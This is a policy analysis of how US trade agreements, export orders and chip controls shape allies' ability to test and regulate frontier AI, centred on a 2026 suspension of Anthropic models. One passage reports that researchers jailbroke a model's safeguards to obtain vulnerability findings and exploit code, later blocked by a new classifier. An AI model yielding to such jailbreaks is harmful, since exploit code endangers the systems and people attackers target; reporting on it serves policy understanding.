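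### What the agreements contain

The fullest recent statement of what Washington asks for is its agreement with Malaysia, a trading partner rather than a treaty ally. Trump signed it in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. According to the American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), Malaysia accepts these limits:

- It may not impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact". A tax with neutral wording could therefore break the promise if nearly everyone who pays it is American.
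- It must refrain from measures that discriminate against American digital services. A footnote adds that Malaysia has the right to regulate in the public interest.
- It may not make American companies hand over, or give access to, "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business.
- It must consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement with another country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests".

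In an annex, Malaysia also agreed to drop an existing requirement that American social media and cloud providers make a contribution, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Malaysia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade including cybersecurity*.

Cambodia signed a similar agreement on the same day. USTR's *The United States and Cambodia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* calls it legally binding, and Digital Policy Alert's *United States-Cambodia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* records a ban on technology-transfer conditions that opens in the same words as Malaysia's. Both countries also promised to remove "duplicative or unnecessary testing". In Cambodia's case, this might affect safety testing of a medical device that contains AI, but probably not of an online chatbot, because the text in the World Trade Institute's *Cambodia* places the promise among the rules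 on technical standards for goods.

South Korea made a looser commitment in a joint fact sheet with the United States in November 2025. The two countries agreed to ensure that American companies face no discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" in digital laws, including rules on online platforms and the fees that internet providers want from heavy users of their networks. The fact sheet does not ban requests for source code. But "unnecessary barriers" covers more than discrimination, since the United States could still consider a law that treats every company alike an unnecessary barrier.

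Among the allies compared here, Canada and Japan have the firmest obligations, and both date from Trump's first term.

| Agreement | Limits on digital rules | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) | Demands for source code and algorithms | Binding since 2020 |
| US-Japan digital trade agreement | Demands for source code and algorithms | Binding since 2020 |
| Malaysia | Demands for source code and other proprietary knowledge; discrimination; discriminatory digital taxes | Binding once both countries complete their legal procedures |
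| Cambodia | Technology-transfer conditions; discriminatory digital taxes | Binding, according to the USTR |
| South Korea, joint fact sheet | Discrimination and unnecessary barriers | Political commitment |
| Britain, Tech Prosperity Deal | None | No legal obligations |

After signing, the Malaysian agreement still had to go to each country's legislature, and it takes effect only 60 days after the two governments notify each other that they have finished this step, unless they choose another date (Thompson Hine, *U.S., Malaysia Sign Reciprocal Trade Agreement*, 2025).

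### Why source code is in trade agreements

Source code is the instructions that programmers write to make software work. Governments began to protect it in trade agreements because some countries were demanding foreign companies' code as a condition of entering their markets. Jones and her co-authors doubt that the clauses help much. The governments that make such demands have not signed them, and a company cannot normally invoke a clause itself, so it has to persuade its own government to act.

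In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for these clauses to keep room to regulate AI, but two years later the US brought them back in its agreement with Malaysia. New Zealand has stopped negotiating them, after the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the state, found that an earlier clause did not deal adequately with Māori concerns about bias in algorithms.

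Technology companies want wider protection. In October 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, complained to the USTR about "forced disclosure of source code, algorithms, model weights and training data", according to The Express Tribune's *Warren accuses AI firms of trying to curb oversight in trade accord* (2026). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The USMCA lets governments demand details of a model only during an investigation. In July 2026 Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, urged Greer to drop the secrecy provisions from any revised agreement and give regulators access even without a formal investigation. How far Canada can regulate frontier models may therefore depend partly on the outcome of this US dispute.

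### A testing law read against the Malaysian clause

Suppose an ally signs a trade deal with the Malaysian wording, then passes a law requiring companies to let government testers examine any frontier model for 30 days before release. A lawyer for an American lab would probably work through the text in this order.

1. *Is the test a condition of doing business?* It is, because the lab cannot sell the model without it. Voluntary testing, which is what Britain has now, would not engage the clause at all.

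2. *Does the test require access to something protected?* If testers only type questions into the model as a customer would, the government can argue that the lab has given up no secrets. The lab can reply that "access to a particular technology" covers even this. Jones and her co-authors point out that trade agreements leave "source code" undefined, and that a reasonable reading could include the interface through which outside software connects to a model. Thorough audits need more than that, such as the weights and records of training. These fit "other proprietary knowledge" without much strain.

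3. *Does an exception apply?* The most useful one lets a regulatory body or court require source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". The government would say that each test is a specific examination of one model. The lab would say that a duty covering every model is general by definition, and that the word "specific" must exclude something. Critics of earlier American agreements read them as the lab would, as allowing access case by case and leaving no room for checks in advance like those in the AI Act.

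The ban covers technology and proprietary knowledge, but the exception covers only source code and algorithms. A model's weights aren't written as code, so a government that demands them could violate the ban without qualifying for the exception.

4. *Who does the testing?* Only regulatory bodies and judicial authorities can use the exception. A research institute without regulatory powers might not qualify, and a private auditor almost certainly would not.

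5. *Does the law discriminate?* Most of the labs it covers would be American. A threshold based on a model's capability would also catch Chinese and French developers, which helps the government's case, and so does the footnote on the public interest. But the footnote belongs to the clause on discrimination and does not extend to the one on source code, where a testing law needs it more.

The answer depends on how the ally writes the law:

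| Version of the law | Likely result under the Malaysian wording |
|---|---|
| A regulator orders access to code after an incident | Survives |
| Government departments buy only models that have passed a test | Survives, because the clause exempts government purchasing |
| Testers question every new model through its ordinary interface | Probably survives |
| Testers inspect the source code of every new model | Open to challenge over "specific" |
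| Labs hand over weights before release | Most exposed |
| A private auditor inspects the code | Exposed, whatever the auditor examines it for |

Smaller exemptions cover financial supervision and software that runs critical infrastructure. A bank regulator could probably demand more of a model that approves loans than a safety institute could.

Better drafting would solve part of the problem. The digital trade agreement between Britain and Ukraine omits the word "specific" and adds "a designated conformity assessment body" to those who may see the code, which leaves room for routine tests before release. But the agreement does not define such a body, so a government that relied on private auditors would still have some doubt about whether they qualify.

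### How a breach would be punished

The Malaysian agreement provides no judges to hear a challenge. If one government thinks the other has broken a provision, it can review the agreement and act under its own law, after consultations "when practicable". In the US, that law includes Section 301, which makes breach of a trade agreement a separate ground for action and normally requires the USTR to retaliate. If the Malaysian deal qualifies as such an agreement, the USTR could act against a testing law because it breaks the clause, without having to argue that the law is unreasonable.

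In practice, the vague wording favours the stronger party. A neutral panel might well accept that testing a dangerous model before release is a "specific examination", but Malaysia would have to persuade the US Trade Representative instead.

Malaysia received rather little protection in return. The agreement leaves the United States free to impose additional tariffs against unfair trade practices, for national security or "for other similar reasons". The tariff rates it promised also rested on the emergency powers that the Supreme Court rejected four months after the signing. South Korea's fact sheet did not keep the country out of the 2026 Section 301 investigations either. The two countries' concessions did little to lower q, the chance of a penalty after yielding.

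As of early December 2026, no government appears to have challenged an AI law under a source-code clause. Few countries have passed laws that would provoke such a challenge, so the absence of cases is weak evidence that the clauses are harmless. The EU's experience with the AI Act suggests that the clauses affect laws mainly during drafting, when outsiders rarely see the effect.

### The Tech Prosperity Deal

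Britain's best-known technology agreement with the United States contains no clauses that limit AI rules. The two governments signed it on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. On AI, the governments "intend" to run joint research programmes, promote exports of chips, data centres and models, and advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, plan to develop standards for measuring models, study the most advanced capabilities and exchange staff.

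The memorandum creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither side to spend money. Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, confirmed the legal position in a written answer in January 2026 and described the deal as a political and policy-level understanding (Parallel Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026). Britain could therefore pass a strict law on frontier models without breaching it. The memorandum does not define "pro-innovation", so ministers could also describe such a law that way.

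The memorandum takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, the wider trade agreement the two countries announced in May 2025. This issue linkage lets either government withhold cooperation on AI until it gets its way on beef or taxes, without having to prove a lack of progress.

Washington used the condition within three months. In December 2025 the New York Times reported that talks had stalled over "broader disagreements". ITPro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* took this to mean partly Britain's digital services tax. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, adds online safety rules and restrictions on American farm products, but does not list AI regulation. Either government would have had to give notice to end the deal, 180 days by default, but the United States could simply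 leave it dormant.

Talks on the technology deal had restarted by February 2026, but those on the tax and online safety remained stuck. British ministers kept praising the arrangement. *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* (Martuscelli, 2026) reported in June that Peter Kyle, then business secretary, had proposed a similar partnership with the EU.

Before Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister that summer, he had indicated that he would enforce digital rules more strongly. But days before he took office, British diplomats were assuring Trump officials that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). In August his government said it was willing to discuss the digital services tax. Politico reported that ministers meant to replace the tax with a global arrangement once one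 existed, which is close to what Britain promised in the 2021 settlement. Starmer's government had reportedly come close to cutting the tax in exchange for lower tariffs, so the threat to it is real, but the suspension of the Tech Prosperity Deal had not been enough to remove it by October.

### What became of the investment pledges

Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, mostly in AI infrastructure. The £150 billion mentioned in Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) was the total for the state visit and included plans from outside the technology industry.

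The memorandum gave neither government any power to hold companies to these promises. Kirkwood reports that companies have since abandoned some of them, and the Guardian reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had pulled out. Public opposition to data centres has also grown. The suspension is not the only possible cause, since investors also have to consider electricity prices, planning permission and their own finances. But the withdrawals mean Britain has less to lose by refusing Washington's demands, and the promised investment is a poor reason to give up a tax when companies may cancel it anyway.

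Chatham House describes a broader bargain, in which Britain accepts deep dependence on American technology and expects market access, frontier technology, intelligence-sharing and influence in return. Kirkwood doubts that the benefits justify this dependence and asks whether ministers will give up regulatory powers in exchange for closer ties. The memorandum cannot force them to do so, but the two governments are negotiating a binding agreement that could.

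### A binding digital agreement with Britain

In October 2026 the Trade Justice Movement, a British coalition of campaign groups, published *The Price of the Deal*, an analysis of how American-style digital clauses would affect British law. AFTINET, an Australian group that campaigns on trade, summarises the main argument about AI in *UK-US Digital Trade Agreement puts Big Tech regulation at risk*. The coalition argues that clauses protecting source code and algorithms would make it much harder to require safety tests, independent audits or information about how systems work. It also expects trouble for Ofcom, which relies on information about platforms' algorithms to enforce the Online Safety Act. And it warns that broad non-discrimination rules could threaten the digital services tax without explicitly banning it. The tax applies only to companies with more than £500 million of global revenue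 and £25 million from British users, so American companies pay a large share of it.

The worked example supports the coalition on mandatory testing before release. The warning about Ofcom seems too strong if Britain gets the Malaysian wording, because Ofcom is a regulator and could still demand algorithms in a specific investigation. Its power to make routine requests for information would be less secure.

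The technology industry wants more than protection for source code. The Disruptive Competition Project, an American industry blog, has called for an agreement that bases fines on a company's British turnover instead of its global turnover, and for a "do-no-harm approach" to new digital regulation. That approach would require officials to consider how a rule might harm innovation before they propose it, which could slow even an AI bill that did not require access to source code.

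Britain has no general law on frontier AI, and Narayan has refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*). But ministers are seeking narrower powers. In mid-October they proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms, wherever they are (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). Inspecting one named company would fit the Malaysian exception fairly well, but a standing programme of tests would fit it badly.

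In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers for access to models and of rules on safety evidence before release among the gaps in British law. A source-code clause makes roughly the kind of law needed to fill these gaps risky. If ministers sign the trade agreement first, they will have to draft any such law to fit its terms. If Parliament legislates first, British negotiators can ask for an exemption for an existing law, which is usually easier than asking for one to cover a future law.

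Jones and her co-authors proposed two solutions in 2024. They preferred that Britain drop source-code clauses and rely on trade-secret laws. If it kept the clauses, they wanted it to define source code narrowly, exclude the interfaces that auditors use, and exempt any assessment "carried out by or on behalf of" a regulator. With that exemption, a regulator could have AISI or a private laboratory test every frontier model before release. The Malaysian text, which the United States signed a year later, has no such exemption.

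## Access to American frontier models

The clauses on source code matter only if a regulator can get access to a model. Access to the most capable models depends on a few American companies and, as became clear in June 2026, on the US Commerce Department. On 12 June the department barred all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide for almost three weeks. The department made no demands about other countries' AI rules, but allied governments now had to consider how much they would lose if Washington cut off access again, and whether regulating American labs could provoke it to do so.

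### Why regulators need the models

Mythos, the Anthropic model that alarmed US officials in April, finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Defenders who have it can repair their systems before attackers break in, so Anthropic kept it from the public and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. By June these included health, communications, power and water organisations in more than 15 countries, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026).

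Regulators also need to know what a model can do before they write rules for it, or even warn their banks about it, and the developer's word is not ideal evidence. In Britain, AISI assesses what models can do. The Brussels think tank CEPS reports in *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) that AISI found the April version, Mythos Preview, completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70 per cent of the time. Under its voluntary arrangement with Anthropic, AISI also helped test the safeguards of Fable 5, the company's next public model, in the weeks before its launch.

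The EU had no such arrangement with Anthropic. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access when they learned that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use. No European institution could see the findings.

### Europe's wait for Mythos

OpenAI was quicker to cooperate than Anthropic. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission a model, while Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, responded that the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, would secure access to Mythos "if needed" once its enforcement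 powers began in August.

That threat was weaker than it sounds. The AI Act applies to models that a company puts on the European market, so a lab that keeps a model out of Europe may have no obligations to the AI Office. And if US law forbids a lab to share a model with foreigners, a European order to share it would force the lab to break one of the two laws. The lab would probably obey US law, because its staff and headquarters are in the United States.

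In late May, Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Over the following weekend, Anthropic told them that ENISA could join Glasswing, which would make it the first EU agency to get the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to settle the terms. The EU needed a framework for secure access on its own side, according to a source cited in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* adds that it was also unresolved how far Anthropic could see into EU systems when European bodies used the model.

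### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and was open to everyone, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. At 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Lutnick. The department's export-control bureau helped to draft it, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

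The letter told Anthropic to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models remained available.

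The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later said the cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the exercise on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the New York Times reported that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities.

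Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but argued that they should do so through a process set by statute, with clear rules and technical evidence. Officials reportedly gave the company ninety minutes.

### What the allies asked for

Downing Street asked the White House over the weekend to exempt Britain from the Anthropic ban. A source told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of this, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. US officials indicated that if they relaxed the order, they would more likely do so for the whole world (City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). The wording of the refusal rests on one anonymous source, but Britain received no exemption.

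G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Three diplomats described talks there about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The Jerusalem Post reports that several delegations raised the idea mainly with Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner, and that the partners could be countries or companies.

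Macron led the effort to get around the US ban on Anthropic's models. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he met Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, on the last day of the G7 summit. The Toronto-based G7 Research Group notes that founders and chief executives of AI companies had never before joined the leaders for a working session.

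According to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, the leaders promised closer coordination on advanced AI and asked finance officials, regulators and cyber experts to study its effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs. They did not agree on a trusted-partner scheme. Amodei also met Trump at the summit, and Trump later said he no longer saw Anthropic as a threat to national security. In May the Commission had needed only Anthropic's agreement, but it now needed the US government's consent as well. By 25 June it had held its own talks with the White House.

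### How the models came back

On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick said Anthropic no longer needed an export licence. In return, the company agreed to look actively for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

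Anthropic promised US agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards for those models. It also promised to tell them about significant jailbreaks, show them its threat reports before publication and set aside computing power for their tests. Its list of commitments includes no such promises to AISI, ENISA or any other foreign body. Anthropic hopes the arrangement could become a template for global coordination, but for now it mainly gives the US government more information.

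The settlement also changed Fable for users abroad. Working with the US government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. A programmer in Berlin therefore uses a version of Fable whose limits Anthropic worked out with American officials. This resembles the Brussels effect, in which EU rules shape products used elsewhere, but here the influence came from the US government.

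Allied lobbying may have helped, but the published terms all concern Anthropic's safeguards and its duties to the US government. Foreign users regained access to Fable because the US government lifted the order for everyone, as its officials had indicated it would.

ENISA had to wait longer for Mythos. The Next Web reported in June that the agency was among the users the order cut off, but it had probably been offered access and not yet received it. The Commission first confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it (AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). ENISA still did not have the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

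The export controls account for only 18 of the roughly 100 days between Anthropic's offer and that confirmation. Washington may have caused more of the delay, because at the end of June Anthropic was coordinating with the government over when foreign Glasswing partners could return. But The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. ENISA had already received another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). Both labs are subject to the same government, so much of the difference probably came from Anthropic's caution, its worse relations with the administration, or the terms it was negotiating with the EU.

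### The guarantee the EU did not get

In late June, Roberto Viola, the European Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign the EU's entry into Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that his first request was guaranteed access to advanced American chips and AI models. He returned without even an informal assurance.

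Reiners adds that US controls on frontier models have only tightened since the G7 summit. This is hard to reconcile with the end of the June order, unless Reiners means officials' case-by-case decisions. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported on 18 July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Such decisions are harder for an ally to plan around than a published rule.

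Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, argues that only the US government can meaningfully guarantee continued access, because an export order overrides any contract in which a lab promises European customers continuous service. Chavez proposes that Washington cut off trusted partners only for listed reasons, such as a serious security breach or the theft of a model. It would normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem, choose the narrowest measure that works, and keep essential services such as health care running. Congress would eventually have to put these limits into law, because a president can cancel a predecessor's promise.

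The United States has made comparable promises before. The administration has assured the United Arab Emirates of continued access to American chips as long as it keeps to agreed security terms, and officials called that promise "ironclad". An older precedent is GPS. The American military deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000, and in 2007 the government committed to building future satellites without the ability to do so.

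The GPS promise is more credible than the chip promise because the United States gives up the means of breaking it. For AI, the closest equivalent would be to let an ally run a copy of a model's weights on its own computers. Labs and security agencies would resist that because someone could steal the copy. A promise about Mythos would therefore probably have to rely on law and reputation.

### Whether it was a kill switch

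European politicians said the order proved that Washington had a "kill switch", the power to turn off technology that other countries depend on. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that the episode showed technological sovereignty "was never abstract". Alarm in France crossed party lines. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for the French lab Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of a digital colony. Gabriel Attal, a centrist presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz.

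Such remarks often claim both that Washington can cut its allies off and that it did so as a deliberate move against them. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis accepts the first claim but rejects the second. According to press reports, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, including Americans. If so, they wanted the models offline for everyone, not reserved for the United States.

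Christakis then asks why the order singled out foreigners, and finds the answer in the available laws:

- Export-control law covers the transfer of technology to foreign nationals, even inside the United States. It gives no obvious power over an American who uses an American model at home.
- The emergency economic powers require a threat that comes at least largely from abroad, and the president would have had to declare a national emergency.
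- The Defense Production Act mainly lets the government direct production and put its own orders first. It is a poor fit for recalling a product.
- No agency can recall AI software as the Food and Drug Administration can act against a drug.

According to this account, officials used the only tool that worked immediately, which happened to treat Americans and foreigners differently. In the 1990s, the US similarly restricted exports of strong encryption while leaving Americans free to use it.

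Reiners reaches the same conclusion, arguing that a White House that wanted to coerce allies would have other ways to do so, most of which would not require ordering its most profitable companies to shut off their services. Chavez also describes the order as a general withdrawal from foreign markets, since it named no country.

These arguments are convincing about coercion, since no one has reported that Washington asked any ally to change a law in return for access to Fable. By contrast, when Trump and Lutnick threatened tariffs over the DMA, they named the rules they wanted removed.

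Christakis's case has two weak points. It depends on anonymous accounts of what officials intended, and the government's letter gave no reasons that outsiders could check. It also relies on Americans having lost the models too, but American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, while Glasswing partners abroad waited at least a few more days. Haste and greater trust in domestic companies could explain that order, but it still favoured Americans.

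The order was well meant but flawed. As Christakis points out, it kept the model from a French or British expert defending critical infrastructure but did not apply to an American criminal. The US also did not consult its allies or give them notice. But Europeans cannot easily object to the stated aim, because European supporters of AI safety want regulators to be able to restrict a powerful model whose safeguards may have failed. European authorities with the same warning would also have faced pressure to act.

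### What an ally loses with one model

The loss from a withdrawn model is the difference between that model and the best one still available. If a programmer saves ten hours a week with Fable and nine with GPT-5.5, losing Fable adds one hour of work a week. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), written a week into the ban, judged the short-term damage to Europe small because GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Fable, open models were only months behind, and European governments had not yet built American models deeply into public services.

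Cyber defenders lost more, but only because they lost access to Mythos. Fable would have been little use to them because it refuses much cybersecurity work. Since July, it has passed blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which had stayed online throughout. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said that Europe was better off without these models because of their risks. Christakis and *AI Frontiers* disagree, arguing that giving up the models would not stop attackers from using similar ones and would leave Europe's banks and hospitals with more unrepaired flaws.

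Regulators have no substitute for access to a specific model, because testing GPT-5.5 cannot show AISI what Mythos 5 can do. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that the restrictions on foreign safety institutes weaken the evidence and cooperation that governments would need in a shared crisis. The effect on AI safety policy was therefore worse than the effect on the economy, though it was also brief.

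Substitutes protect an ally that loses access to an American model only if Washington doesn't withdraw them as well. OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 came while Fable was still offline, which suggests that American labs share this risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the best American model is worth 100 to an ally's economy, the next American model 95 and the best model from elsewhere 80. Losing the best American model would reduce that value by 5, and losing all American models would reduce it by 20.

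The second figure depends heavily on Chinese models. Reiners describes Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi as comparable to American models and much cheaper to run. Because their developers publish the weights, a company that has downloaded a copy can keep using it whatever any government decides. These models raise security concerns, but they limit how much Washington could gain by threatening to withdraw American ones. Farrell and Newman's theory predicts that any chokepoint gives less leverage when there are other suppliers.

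### Restraint or independence

An ally could respond to the events of June by avoiding rules that might annoy Washington, or by trying to depend less on American models. Avoiding such rules makes sense only if it lowers the risk of losing access. In the earlier inequality, this reduction is p − q, the chance of a cut-off if the ally regulates minus the chance if it does not.

Suppose an allied government put its risk of losing access to American frontier models at 3 per cent if it regulated AI strictly and 1 per cent if it showed restraint. After the US order, it raised those estimates to 12 and 10 per cent. Restraint would still reduce the risk by only 2 percentage points. But the risk that remains even with restraint would have risen from 1 to 10 per cent, and only alternative suppliers or a guarantee of access could reduce the damage from that.

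The actual order resembles this example. Britain had no law on frontier models, and its institute had helped to test Fable. The EU had the AI Act and was openly discussing using it to get access to Mythos. Both lost access to Fable on the same evening, and both regained it on the same day. OpenAI's quick cooperation with ENISA also did not suggest that having an AI law shuts a government out.

On the other hand, few people knew before June that the Commerce Department could cut off the world's access to a commercial model in an evening. Now officials around the world know it, and a future administration might deliberately use the power against a government whose rules it disliked. That would raise p without raising q. Fear of this kind is one reason for Britain's hesitation over its own frontier AI bill, although the fear predates the order.

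The Commission denied that it was holding back. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), Regnier said it was eager to cooperate but that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". The Commission fined Google three weeks after the models returned, which supports the denial. But the fine concerned the DMA, so it is weak evidence of how strictly the AI Office will treat American labs.

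The evidence for a turn to independence is easier to find, but much of it predates the order. The Commission had already launched its plan to reduce dependence on foreign technology, which would favour European firms in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI. On 5 June, a week before the letter to Anthropic, the US ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, complained about European efforts to "decouple" (Dawn's *Envoy warns EU to side with US in ‘AI war’ with China* (2026)). The order gave the plan's supporters a vivid example, but it may have had more effect on later policy. In July the Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI that aims to build its capacity to evaluate models and to create formal arrangements for secure access, according to German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

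Full independence from American models looks unaffordable for Europe for now. *AI Frontiers* notes that Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and still had weaker models than OpenAI and Anthropic. It recommends that Europe also make itself useful to the American labs, which are short of computing power. Anthropic had agreed to pay xAI, a direct competitor, $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity. A lab with large data centres and many customers in Europe would have more reason to fight an order that cut Europe off, and the US government would have more to lose by issuing one.

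Chavez infers from the requests for a trusted-partner scheme that allies want access on agreed terms more than they want to leave. The scheme's effect on regulation would depend on its design. A binding guarantee would lower the risk of a cut-off whether or not an ally regulated. If Washington could instead revise the list of partners at will, a government on it could lose its place and could expect its AI rules to count for or against it. That could give the United States leverage over allied rules, which it did not seek in June. The UAE's assistant foreign minister, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that including partners would allow them to apply "similar standards" in controlling the technology, so at least one government already expects membership to involve some alignment of rules. By mid-October the scheme was still only under discussion.

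## American chips, cloud services and data centres

An ally that doesn't trust Washington to keep American models available can run other models in data centres on its own soil. It would still need chips, most of which are designed in America, and it might hire an American company to operate the data centres. Washington has rewritten its chip controls twice since January 2025. Apart from one social media post by Trump, it does not seem to have made access to chips conditional on how an ally regulates AI. Its conditions have mostly concerned China.

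### What US law can reach

AI computing has several layers, and an ally can depend on the United States at one layer without depending on it at another.

| Layer | Main suppliers | How US law reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and other American companies | Directly, because the companies are American |
| Chip manufacture and supply | TSMC in Taiwan, with Dutch, Japanese and South Korean suppliers | Through export controls that extend to many foreign-made chips |
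| Cloud operator | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with smaller European rivals | Directly if the operator is American, wherever its computers are |
| Data centre | Local and foreign owners | Only through the chips or the operator, since the site comes under the host country's law |

US export law can cover a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Germany, even though the chip never enters the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the Commerce Department claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or software. The controls also apply after a chip's first sale, so a German owner may need American permission to pass it on.

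The US can regulate American cloud operators abroad because international law lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies abroad, as well as what happens on its territory. A Microsoft data centre in Frankfurt is therefore subject to both German and American law. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data under a valid US order, wherever they store it. Sanctions can go further. According to the law firm Steptoe, US sanctions on the International Criminal Court in The Hague forced it to abandon American digital services.

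An order to American cloud companies could interrupt an ally's services within a day, as the June order did with Anthropic's models. A ban on new chips would work more slowly. If an ally replaces a fifth of its chips each year and its computing needs double annually, then a year into a ban it would have 80 per cent of its original capacity but need 200 per cent, so it could meet only 40 per cent of its needs.

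### Who runs the data centres

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how much computing outside the United States has an American operator. In 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute" projects. They checked the sources and searched by hand where the tool found nothing clear. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion. Because few projects publish their computing capacity, the researchers used investment as a stand-in for it.

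| | All projects | All investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company operates | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| American company has any role | 27% | 68% | 41% | 93% |
| Company from the host country operates | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| No known operator | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than one project in five, but these include many of the most expensive. These companies have some role, such as supplying hardware or money, in nearly all the AI investment. Every AI project that disclosed its chips used American designs.

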